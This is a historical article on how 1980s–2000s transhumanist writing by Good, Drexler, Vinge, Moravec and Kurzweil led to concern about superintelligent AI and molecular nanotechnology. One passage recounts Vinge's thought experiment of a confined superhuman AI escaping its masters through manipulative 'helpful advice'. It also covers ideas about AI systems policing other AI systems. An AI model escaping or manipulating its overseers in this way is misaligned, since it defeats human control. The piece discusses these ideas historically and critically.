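# How transhumanist and futurist writing of the 1980s to 2000s led to concern about AI and molecular nanotechnology

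## What do the main ideas and groups in this history mean?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. In the 1980s and 1990s a few writers, many of them transhumanists, argued that within decades there would be machines more intelligent than any person and factories that assemble products molecule by molecule. Most of their readers looked forward to both. A minority came to believe that either technology could end the human species, and members of this minority founded some of the first organisations to work on the danger.

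In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957, before the movement began. He credits the philosopher Max More with the first definition in the modern sense. Bostrom took part in much of the history he describes, so he judges the movement as an insider. Transhumanism differs from ordinary medicine in that it also aims to enhance healthy people. For example, a doctor might give a memory drug to a patient with dementia, but a transhumanist would also offer it to a healthy person who wants to remember more than anyone ever has. Bostrom points out that none of this depends on exotic machinery, though that was what the writers in this history cared about most.

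### Machines that outthink people

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including physics, fiction writing and negotiation. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

The argument that such a thing might arrive abruptly comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument has three steps:

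1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers in their turn. The process would repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good named this runaway the intelligence explosion. The first two steps are nearly true by definition, but the third assumes that the gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next, which Good's short statement leaves out. Suppose the first machine is 10 points better than its human designers on some scale of ability, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20 and never passes it. If each generation gains at least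 as much as the last, the total has no ceiling. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the three steps alone support only the claim that it could, and they do not establish how long it would take.

Good gave an early warning about ultraintelligent machines as well as early support for them, but people who quote him have tended to leave the warning out. He opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He went on to call such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history ends the quotation just before this condition, as does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *The Coming Technological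 Singularity* (1993), a paper by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that did much to spread Good's idea, includes the condition. Vinge still complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences.

The technological singularity, the term in Vinge's title, is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast, or too strangely, to foresee. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. By analogy, forecasting breaks down at the technological singularity. A forecaster in 1993 could extend the curve of computer speed to 2020 with some confidence, but couldn't use it to predict what a mind smarter than their own would do with the computers.

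An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, while the singularity is the break in predictability that might result. People often use the terms as synonyms, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "singularity" as a later name for "intelligence explosion". The distinction is useful because Vinge thought the singularity could also come about through computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. "Singularity" also has an older, looser sense. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague John von Neumann had talked of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, only faster.

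### Matter, bodies and minds

Molecular manufacturing means building products by using programmed machines to position molecules. Chip factories work from the top down, laying material on a surface and carving parts of it away. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed working from the bottom up, with a molecular machine called an assembler that would build structures by following instructions. The arrangement of atoms matters because it can make materials very different, as with coal and diamond, which are both mostly carbon. An assembler could also build another assembler, so thirty rounds of copying would turn one into about a billion. For this reason, Drexler's readers expected the products to be cheap, and some of them expected trouble. Nobody has built an assembler. Drexler and his followers called the idea nanotechnology, but the word now also covers more conventional research on very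 small structures. Bostrom noted in 2005 that little of the work then receiving billions in funding fitted Drexler's vision.

Cryonics is the practice of preserving legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in his book *The Prospect of Immortality*. In January 1967, newspapers reported the first case, in which the Cryonics Society of California had injected James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor, with an anticoagulant and placed him in a metal capsule of liquid nitrogen. Freezing causes massive cell damage, so revival would require repairing the body cell by cell, and molecular machines seemed like a possible way to do that.

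Uploading would go further by transferring a mind from its body to a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it through automatic microscopes. The second is to work out from the scan how the neurons connect, and combine that map with computational models of each type of neuron. The third is to run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, a woman who died at eighty might resume her life as software, with her childhood memories intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether she would be conscious and whether she would be the same woman.

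The last term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a hundred million people would be terrible, but it would not count if the survivors could rebuild, because the term covers only disasters from which humanity could not recover.

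### Why AI and nanotechnology were one subject

People who worried about AI in 1995 also talked about molecular machines, mainly because of an argument that each technology would make the other easier to develop. A product with every atom precisely placed could have an astronomical number of parts, too many for human engineers to design, but a capable AI might design it quickly. Molecular manufacturing, in turn, could transform "sand into supercomputers", in Bostrom's phrase. Many forecasters regarded a shortage of computing power as a chief obstacle to AI, and Vinge based his own forecast largely on the trend in hardware. On this argument, whichever technology came first would hasten the other. Uploading was linked to both, because tiny machines might scan the brain and the resulting mind would need a very fast computer.

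The loop is an argument about timing and gives no reason to think either technology is possible. The link from nanotechnology to AI is also weaker than it looked, because computers kept getting faster through ordinary chip-making, without assemblers.

Another, plainer reason was that the same people worked on both AI and nanotechnology. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* discussed AI at length alongside molecular machines. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote its introduction and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. According to *California Dreamin’*, the historian McCray's account of these circles, a Stanford computer scientist sponsored Drexler's 1988 course on nanotechnology, and American publishers gave his second book, *Nanosystems*, their 1992 prize for computer science, although its subject was closer to chemistry. Christine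 Peterson, who was then married to Drexler, told McCray that programmers took to nanotechnology because they liked the idea that they could "do with atoms what you can do with bits".

### The 1970s and the L5 Society

McCray traces this enthusiasm to a debate about limits to growth. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, presented *The Limits to Growth*, a report that set off a fierce debate over whether economies and populations had to stop growing before resources ran out. California's governor, Jerry Brown, spoke in 1976 of "an era of limits". Some technically minded people refused to accept such limits. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, had asked his students in 1969 whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and spent the following years designing self-contained colonies in open space.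 He estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, on assumptions that McCray calls optimistic. Two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, founded the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to promote such settlements. They named it after a point in space where gravitational forces balance and a colony could stay in place. The society had chapters in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego, and California was home to about a third of all American pro-space groups. It never had many more than 5,000 members, most of them young, single and male. Drexler was among its early organisers and worked as O'Neill's research assistant while he was an undergraduate at MIT. When he turned from asteroids to molecules, he still refused to accept limits to growth, and he and Peterson first looked for supporters among the space enthusiasts they already knew.

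### The groups

Six organisations appear repeatedly below. Sources sometimes give different founding dates for the same organisation, usually because a magazine, mailing list or plan came before the formal body.

Alcor, the oldest of these groups, preserves people cryonically. Bostrom dates it to 1972, which is consistent with McCray's account that Fred and Linda Chamberlain published a manual on the procedure that year and went on to form the group in southern California. The Foresight Institute set out to prepare the world for nanotechnology and to make its arrival safe. Bostrom, McCray and the institute itself all say that Peterson and Drexler founded it in 1986.

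The Extropy Institute ran conferences and an influential mailing list for the Extropians, the optimistic and mostly libertarian wing of transhumanism. Bostrom writes that Max More and Tom Morrow founded it in 1992, four years after their magazine *Extropy* first appeared. Some accounts say 1991, possibly because the mailing list began that year. The World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, was meant to be a broader and more academically respectable umbrella body. Bostrom founded it with the British philosopher David Pearce and gives the date as early 1998. A message he sent to a mailing list at the time supports this date. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) wrote on 30 October that he would meet Pearce that Sunday to plan a British association.

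Two later organisations took up the concern about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had been active on the Extropians' list as a teenager, formed the Singularity Institute in 2000. It came to describe its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, studied existential risks, and Bostrom was its founding director from 2005.

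### The works in order of date

The dates given for the writings also vary. Bostrom's history dates *Engines of Creation* to 1986 in its text and 1985 in its notes, and Ettinger's book on cryonics to 1962 in its text and 1964 in a footnote on the same page. The table gives the usual year of publication for the main works.

| Year | Work | Author | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* | K. Eric Drexler | Popular book on molecular manufacturing and its consequences |
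| 1988 | *Extropy*, first issue | Max More and Tom Morrow, editors | Magazine of the Extropians |
| 1988 | *Mind Children* | Hans Moravec | Book by a robotics researcher on machines as humanity's successors |
| 1990 | *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* | Ed Regis | Humorous reporting on the early transhumanist fringe |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems* | K. Eric Drexler | Technical analysis of molecular machines |
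| 1992 | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Vernor Vinge | Novel with a dangerous superintelligence |
| 1993 | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Vernor Vinge | Paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored |
| 1996 | *Staring into the Singularity* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Online essay, written at about seventeen |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Ray Kurzweil | Popular book of forecasts by an inventor |
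| 2000 | *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | Bill Joy | Magazine essay by a co-founder of Sun Microsystems |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Book-length proposal for AI with safe goals |
| 2002 | *Existential Risks* | Nick Bostrom | Journal paper on ways humanity could end |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | Ray Kurzweil | Bestseller that took the singularity to a wide public |

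## What dangers did Drexler's Engines of Creation describe?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted that molecular machines would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". He wrote that waiting to see whether they worked would lead to millions of deaths "and perhaps end life on Earth". Much of the book is hopeful, though. Drexler also expected cheap goods, cheap spaceflight and the kind of cell repair that cryonicists were counting on. The dangers come from the same ability to arrange atoms as these benefits, so both depend on whether his machines could exist.

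### From ribosomes to assemblers

Drexler began with the ribosome, which he took as proof that programmable machines of molecular size are possible. A ribosome is made of protein and RNA. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a protein in the order given. Drexler compared it to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of punched tape. Biologists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty kinds of molecule, then mixed the molecules in a test tube and got working ribosomes back, with no living cell present.

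Drexler forecast that engineers would first learn to design new proteins. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had little hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler replied that engineers could choose amino acid chains that fold predictably, which should be easier than explaining how natural ones fold. Protein machines would then build tougher machines from other materials, because protein stops working when it dries out or gets too hot. The last step would be the assembler, which would hold a workpiece and bond many kinds of molecules to it at any chosen spot. A ribosome, by comparison, can only add amino acids to the end of a chain.

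Drexler answered most objections from physics by pointing to living cells. Heat makes molecules shake, yet the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads. Radiation breaks chemical bonds, but cells repair the damage. He thought evolution had never produced an assembler because life changes in small steps and could never shut down long enough to replace its protein machinery.

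Living cells are good evidence that molecular machines work, but much weaker evidence for assemblers. No cell makes diamond fibre, as Drexler admitted, and none places arbitrary molecules in arbitrary positions. He reasoned that the basic parts exist and that engineers can combine them, so "assemblers definitely are feasible". That argument doesn't justify "definitely", and the chemist Richard Smalley later attacked the idea on chemical grounds. Drexler was more careful elsewhere in the book, where he conceded that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle's 2004 survey of machines that copy themselves).

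### Sixty-eight billion in ten hours

In Drexler's example, a replicator is an assembler system complete enough to copy itself. It has about a billion atoms and places a million per second, so it makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

Drexler imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy would also copy itself, so the population would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be about 68.7 billion replicators (2^36), whereas the original copying alone would have made only thirty-six. By Drexler's calculation, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, and in another four hours they would outweigh the Sun and all the planets.

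To allow a check of this, the table combines the doubling time in the book with the mass of one replicator. Drexler described a replicator design to his Stanford students in 1988, and Freitas and Merkle put its mass at roughly 10 gigadaltons, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

| Total weight | Doublings, about | Time, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 milligram | 36 | 10 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 56 | 16 hours |
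| 1 tonne | 66 | 18 hours |
| The Earth | 138 | 38 hours |
| The Sun and planets | 156 | 43 hours |

Drexler's 68 billion replicators would together weigh about a milligram. His later figures are also correct, though one depends on when the count starts. The replicators would take about five hours to grow from the weight of the Earth to that of the solar system, so his "another four hours" is right only if counted from the end of the second day.

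Drexler noted that none of this could happen in a bottle, because the chemicals would run out long before. The replicators would use up a kilogram of usable material within sixteen hours. Outside a bottle, growth would still be limited, because only the replicators near the surface of a growing heap can reach fresh material. The heap can grow only as fast as its surface advances, which soon falls far behind doubling.

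The calculation also leaves out energy and heat. Suppose, for illustration, that each new kilogram of replicators gives off ten megajoules, perhaps a third of the heat from burning a kilogram of coal. Growing from half a tonne to a tonne in 1,000 seconds would release five megawatts, as much heat as 2,500 electric heaters produce, from something the size of a large refrigerator. The swarm would overheat unless it grew more slowly. Bacteria double about as fast as Drexler's replicator, yet they have not consumed the planet.

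The danger therefore depended on a separate claim, that engineered replicators could outcompete natural organisms in the wild. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria", able to eat almost anything, could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Readers came to know this as grey goo. The comparison with solar cells is partly sound, since a good cell captures more of the energy in sunlight than a leaf does, but a solar cell doesn't grow, repair itself or find its own raw materials. "A matter of days" is the least supported part, because the replicators would have to keep doubling outdoors at close to the rate they did in the bottle. Drexler played the scenario down in a 2004 paper, which the Foresight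 Institute announced under the title *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*.

### Machines that design

Drexler cared about AI mainly as a source of engineering labour. He separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds and might one day pass for a person in conversation. A technical system could design a better engine without being able to hold a conversation. The Foresight Institute notes in *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history of its own work, that he left open whether machines could be conscious. He could do so because his forecasts depended on how well and how fast machines designed things, not on whether they were conscious.

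Drexler imagined automated engineers that work a million times faster than human ones. At that speed, one day would be worth about 2,700 years of human design work. The United States and the Soviet Union had lived with gaps of several years between their weapons, but Drexler wrote that with swift replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

That figure covers only thinking time. Someone also has to build and test each design, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a metal fatigue test. Tests on molecular parts would be quicker, though no one knows by how much. Still, Drexler's worry requires weaker assumptions than Good's intelligence explosion. Machines that design weapons much faster than people are enough for a dangerous arms race, even if the machines themselves never improve.

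### Accidents, armies and unneeded people

A runaway replicator is the danger people remember from the book. Drexler thought careful builders could avoid such an accident, and most of his chapter on strategy is about what governments might do on purpose.

Drexler saw some sense in meeting the nuclear threat with disarmament and popular resistance, because nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't be used to police its streets. He saw no sense in this approach against replicators and AI, because a state armed with them could "seize and rule (or exterminate) even a nation of Gandhis".

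Drexler's bleakest political fear was that totalitarian states with advanced technology would need "neither workers nor soldiers" and "might well discard most of the population". Without such technology, even a tyrant needs people to work and fight, which gives them a little leverage. The argument holds even if assemblers turn out to be impossible, because it requires only obedient automation good enough to replace workers and soldiers, not grey goo or machines more intelligent than people.

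Drexler wrote less about machines that act against their owners. He listed "Can we trust this AI system?" among the technical disputes to come, and suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions keep other institutions in check. The analogy is weak because human institutions consist of people with roughly equal abilities, while the machines he described might differ in speed by a factor of a million.

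### Why Drexler opposed a ban

Drexler considered whether these dangers were a reason to stop the research, and concluded that they were not. He argued that if individual researchers refrained, others would carry on, and that if one democracy banned the research, a more repressive state would take the lead.

Drexler thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but still almost impossible. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so negotiators can define what a treaty forbids. That would be harder for nanotechnology and AI, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way, with medical or commercial rewards at each step. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines and software, possibly written by "some hacker in a basement". Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying hostile nuclear powers and then trusting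 the conqueror to watch the whole world forever.

Drexler also criticised the alternatives. He argued that a secret crash programme would leak, and that the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could. He thought a balance of power would be too unstable. Joint development with the Soviets interested him more, and he pointed out that real arms control would require each side to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that it would amount to cooperation anyway. But he thought sharing the technology would only produce two well-armed sides, which he compared to gunmen with weapons drawn, equal in power until one fires.

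The case against a ban is strongest where equipment is cheap and easy to hide. Drexler assumed this would be true of both AI and molecular nanotechnology, but he couldn't know, because nobody had built the hardware yet. He did leave room for "selective, intelligently targeted delay".

### What he proposed, and what each proposal assumes

Drexler's plan began with the democracies keeping their lead in software and biotechnology. He wanted them to stay far enough ahead to proceed slowly, because people who fear losing a race panic. They would do their riskiest work in sealed laboratories, keep some details of the first assemblers secret, and use "limited assemblers", which can make only certain products.

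The lead is useful only if the leader knows how far ahead it is, rivals don't strike first, and the leader can be trusted with what Drexler called "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He relied on checks and balances and the rule of law to make the leader trustworthy. In an essay in the Foresight Institute's archive, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that the greatest danger would come just as these technologies emerged. Roughly equal countries would feel pressure to start rearming before their rivals, and once their forces stood close together at sea and in space, the first to strike would have the advantage. Drexler agreed that rough equality was unstable, which is why he wanted to stay ahead. But a country might have to pass through the period that worried Gubrud before it reached a comfortable lead.

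Limited designs protect against accidents. In a medical example from Freitas and Merkle, a factory could make tiny devices under controlled conditions, and doctors could inject them and later remove them, so no device would ever need to copy itself inside a patient. A device that cannot copy itself would also be simpler and more efficient than one that can. But this remedy assumes that builders want to be safe, so it does not protect against a government that wants a weapon.

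To defend against deliberate attacks, Drexler proposed automated systems he called active shields, which would protect without threatening anyone. He explained the idea with missiles, at a time when Washington was debating defences in space. His example was satellites that would fire only when they detected a massive launch, ignore single rockets, and be unable to identify whose missiles they were shooting at. No military could use them to attack or to blockade space, and other countries could inspect the designs to confirm this. A shield against replicators would itself consist of molecular machines and work somewhat like an immune system for the whole planet.

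Drexler gave two reasons to expect defence to win. Immune systems and armies had held off attackers of a similar kind, and defenders fighting at home have prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. But his examples were successes, and immune systems also fail. Diseases have wiped out whole populations. A defence that usually works offers little reassurance if a single failure could end life on Earth.

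The shields also depended on the other parts of the plan. Drexler conceded that he couldn't predict the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with replicators. His shields would only have to stop what attackers could gather in secret, because the leading power would already have used its strength to keep opponents from catching up. Yet in the next chapter he wanted this power to look unthreatening and to leave every government in control of its own territory. He admitted that strength made a nonthreatening posture "doubly difficult". The shields would also need designs from automated engineers with a million-year advantage, so the plan required trustworthy AI before anyone could be safe from replicators.

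Drexler's last proposal was a way of settling technical arguments. He complained that experts argued in the press until the public judged every claim by who paid for it. His remedy came from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Journalists had called it a "science court", and Drexler renamed it a fact forum. Each side would list its key factual claims in order of importance. A referee would then look for statements that both could accept, through argument and cross-examination. Finally, a panel of experts from neighbouring fields, chosen with the consent of both sides, would write up what remained uncertain, without recommending any policy. A forum might establish facts such as how fast a replicator copies itself, but it couldn't decide whether a country should accept the risk.

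### The Foresight Institute

Drexler hoped that "a growing community of people" would work out solutions and publicise them, though he didn't expect sudden public enlightenment. He and Peterson set up the Foresight Institute to bring such people together. It published newsletters and briefings, and held a symposium at MIT in January 1987. In October 1989 it brought scientists from several fields to Palo Alto for its first research conference, on topics from protein design to imaging single atoms.

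The money often came from admirers in business, as it did for many of the people McCray studied. He calls them "visioneers" because they combined a picture of a changed society with detailed engineering studies, and he found that most worked outside the usual research grant system. Two entrepreneurs paid for Foresight's $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, established in 1996 for whoever first built both a molecular-scale robot arm and a molecular-scale computing device. About thirty years after the book, the institute wrote that nobody had claimed the prize.

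In the same account, Foresight writes that the image of grey goo became a major obstacle to scientists taking Drexler seriously, because they didn't want to be blamed for dangers they thought impossible. Drexler's preferred design changed from swarms of free-floating assemblers to a factory about the size of a microwave oven that would contain the machinery. Foresight also kept AI on its agenda. The first post on its blog, in May 2000, announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's early plan for a program that could rewrite its own code.

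### Drexler's later views on AI

Drexler eventually made AI his main subject. *Eric Drexler*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, calls his approach Comprehensive AI Services, which he set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler described a large collection of services, each with a limited job, whereas many people who worried about superintelligence imagined a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. One system might propose chip designs, another test them, and a third look for errors. AI research could speed up in the same way, as companies automated one task after another, without any single system having its own goals or rewriting itself. The idea grows out of his old interest in AI that designs things rather than AI that resembles a person.

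Drexler has kept this view in his essays of 2025 and 2026. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that he accepts that agents are possible but denies that AI needs them to transform the world. He also thinks that safety could come largely from how people arrange a whole system, and less from getting each part's goals right. His argument is weakest on demand, because companies will sell agents, needed or not, if customers find it easier to hand a whole project to an agent than to manage twenty services. One reader of that piece objected to a more basic claim in a recent Drexler essay, that "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". The reader pointed out that a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible. Drexler's claim suits a job of fixed size, such as designing one bridge cheaply, but it fails for goals with no upper limit, which are the ones people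 fear.

Drexler's politics have changed more than his view of machines. In 1986 he wrote that the democracies "cannot afford to give up our lead". He now argues that an arms race is a bad bet for everyone, and that many possible outcomes would leave all sides better off than they are today. On the *About the Author* page of his newsletter, he describes work on "structured transparency and cooperative security", which sounds closer to the inspections and joint projects that he once treated as a possible extra. Rivals would no longer have to trust a leader with overwhelming power, but they would have to recognise a shared interest and verify that the others were acting on it. Drexler thought verification nearly hopeless in 1986, so the newer plan depends heavily on whether he was wrong.

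Drexler has a poor record of predicting when things will happen. A commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* recalled thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last, having expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients by 2026. The same commenter credited him with a better guess in *Engines of Creation*, about a worldwide hypertext system.

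## What did Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil predict, and what risks did they admit?

Drexler wanted machine intelligence mainly for fast engineering work. Three of his contemporaries thought it would be the most important development of the coming century. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to match people by about 2028. Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose companies made software that reads print and recognises speech, predicted human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. All three admitted that people might lose control of the machines they had built, but none proposed that development should stop.

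### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added the fixed range of 2005 to 2030.

Three of Vinge's four routes (AI, networks, and close links between people and computers) depend on better hardware, while the fourth is biology. His main evidence was the hardware trend, but estimates of when computers would match the brain varied widely. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Some participants believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than biologists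 had assumed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a gap of 1,000 closes in fifteen years and a gap of ten billion in fifty. Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in the software, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had moved well past the brain.

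Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong, which was unusual in this literature. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. People would have very powerful hardware that never "woke up", and this would be both a golden age and "an end of progress".

Vinge expected the change to be fast because of how minds solve problems. Animals adapt through natural selection, as some live and others die, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still might leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge acknowledged that this was only an analogy.

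Vinge disagreed with Drexler, who had thought that engineers could keep a superhuman machine behind physical barriers or rules and still use its results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

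At a million to one, five years in the house take less than three minutes outside. The masters could send a sentence or two in that time, so the prisoner would have years to plan but almost no chance to learn how they react. Over a few weeks outside, though, it could have hundreds of exchanges with them, with years of thought before each. That makes escape plausible, but it doesn't establish Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", because a lot depends on how carefully the masters check the advice before they act on it.

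Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is only faster than a human's. He thought "strong superhumanity" was a better guide to the future, and that speed alone might not produce it, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never reach one human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would be even harder to confine, because the people holding it could no longer follow the advice they were supposed to check.

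Vinge thought competition would defeat rules built into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and rivals would build the more able one. He thought the same rivalry would defeat a ban. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he argued, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The strength of this argument depends on how much ability a machine loses by being made safe. Buyers also want machines that do as they're told, so the less restricted product won't always win.

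Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, and he suspected it wasn't the worst. By analogy with the ways people use animals, he suggested that a superhuman mind might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them only to process signals. He recalled Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but said most of his friends didn't believe in it.

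Vinge found some hope in the starting conditions, because small early differences can have large effects. He wanted more work on what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more capable. Many of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this would be the safer route, but concluded that he couldn't say it was. A few amplified people could become "a rather sinister elite", and human minds carry instincts from a violent past that a machine built from scratch might lack.

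### Moravec's successors

Five years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had described machines as humanity's offspring. He expected them to reach human equivalence within forty years, based on a comparison between the retina and computer vision programs. The retina's four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, as those programs do. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's work. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion, or ten thousand times the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers. The method assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina, and it doesn't show what program the computer should run.

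Moravec expected evolution to continue through culture instead of genes. Humans inherit both, he argued, but more and more of their culture is stored in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need human bodies, and our DNA, he wrote, "will find itself out of a job". He described a future in which the human race has been swept away by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insisted that this was not oblivion.

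Moravec wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition, and so they endanger our existence. He thought we should build them anyway, partly because he saw little choice if our culture was to remain viable. He also argued that if we stay as we are, a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the Sun will destroy us sooner or later. A larger and more competent culture can deal with more of these dangers, he argued, and one that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

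The mathematics behind that last claim is sound. If a culture runs a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and that chance falls towards zero over time. But if the culture becomes so capable that the risk halves each century, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, the risks add up to only 2 per cent, so it has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

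But this argument is about the survival of a culture, and a culture of machines would qualify. A reader who cares about people can accept every step and still not want the result. Also, only the point about competition supports hurrying. The natural hazards are weak reasons to take on a new danger within forty years, because humans have lived with viruses and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years and the Sun will not swell for billions.

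Moravec did offer individuals a way to join the machines. A robot surgeon would simulate the top layer of a patient's brain, check the simulation, remove the layer and go on to the next, until the skull was empty and the mind was running on a computer. In the passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, the patient stays conscious throughout, then wakes in a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice". The reviewer found this horrific. Even if the operation worked as Moravec described, it would help only people who could get it and who believed that the copy was still themselves.

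### Kurzweil's curve

Moravec later said that Kurzweil had made nearly all the points he would have made. The one difference he names in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* is that Kurzweil's favourite route to machine intelligence was reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil's larger contribution was a general theory of why all this would come soon.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress builds on itself because people use the tools of one stage to make the next. Success also attracts money and talent, so the rate of growth rises too. When one method reaches its limit, engineers switch to another. His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Speed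 per dollar kept rising as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

From computers he went on to technology in general, and claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. This gave him his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. To get it, count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The 2000s then run at twice the starting rate, the 2010s at four times, and the 2090s at 1,024 times:

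10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

This method overestimates the total, since the rate is lower for most of each decade. If the rate climbs smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. The doubling time affects the total far more. If the rate doubles every 20 years, the century has five doublings, and the total is 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), or 1,240 years.

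| Rate of progress doubles every | Years of progress, closing rates | Years of progress, smooth growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| 20 years | 1,240 | 890 |
| 50 years | 300 | 220 |
| Never | 100 | 100 |

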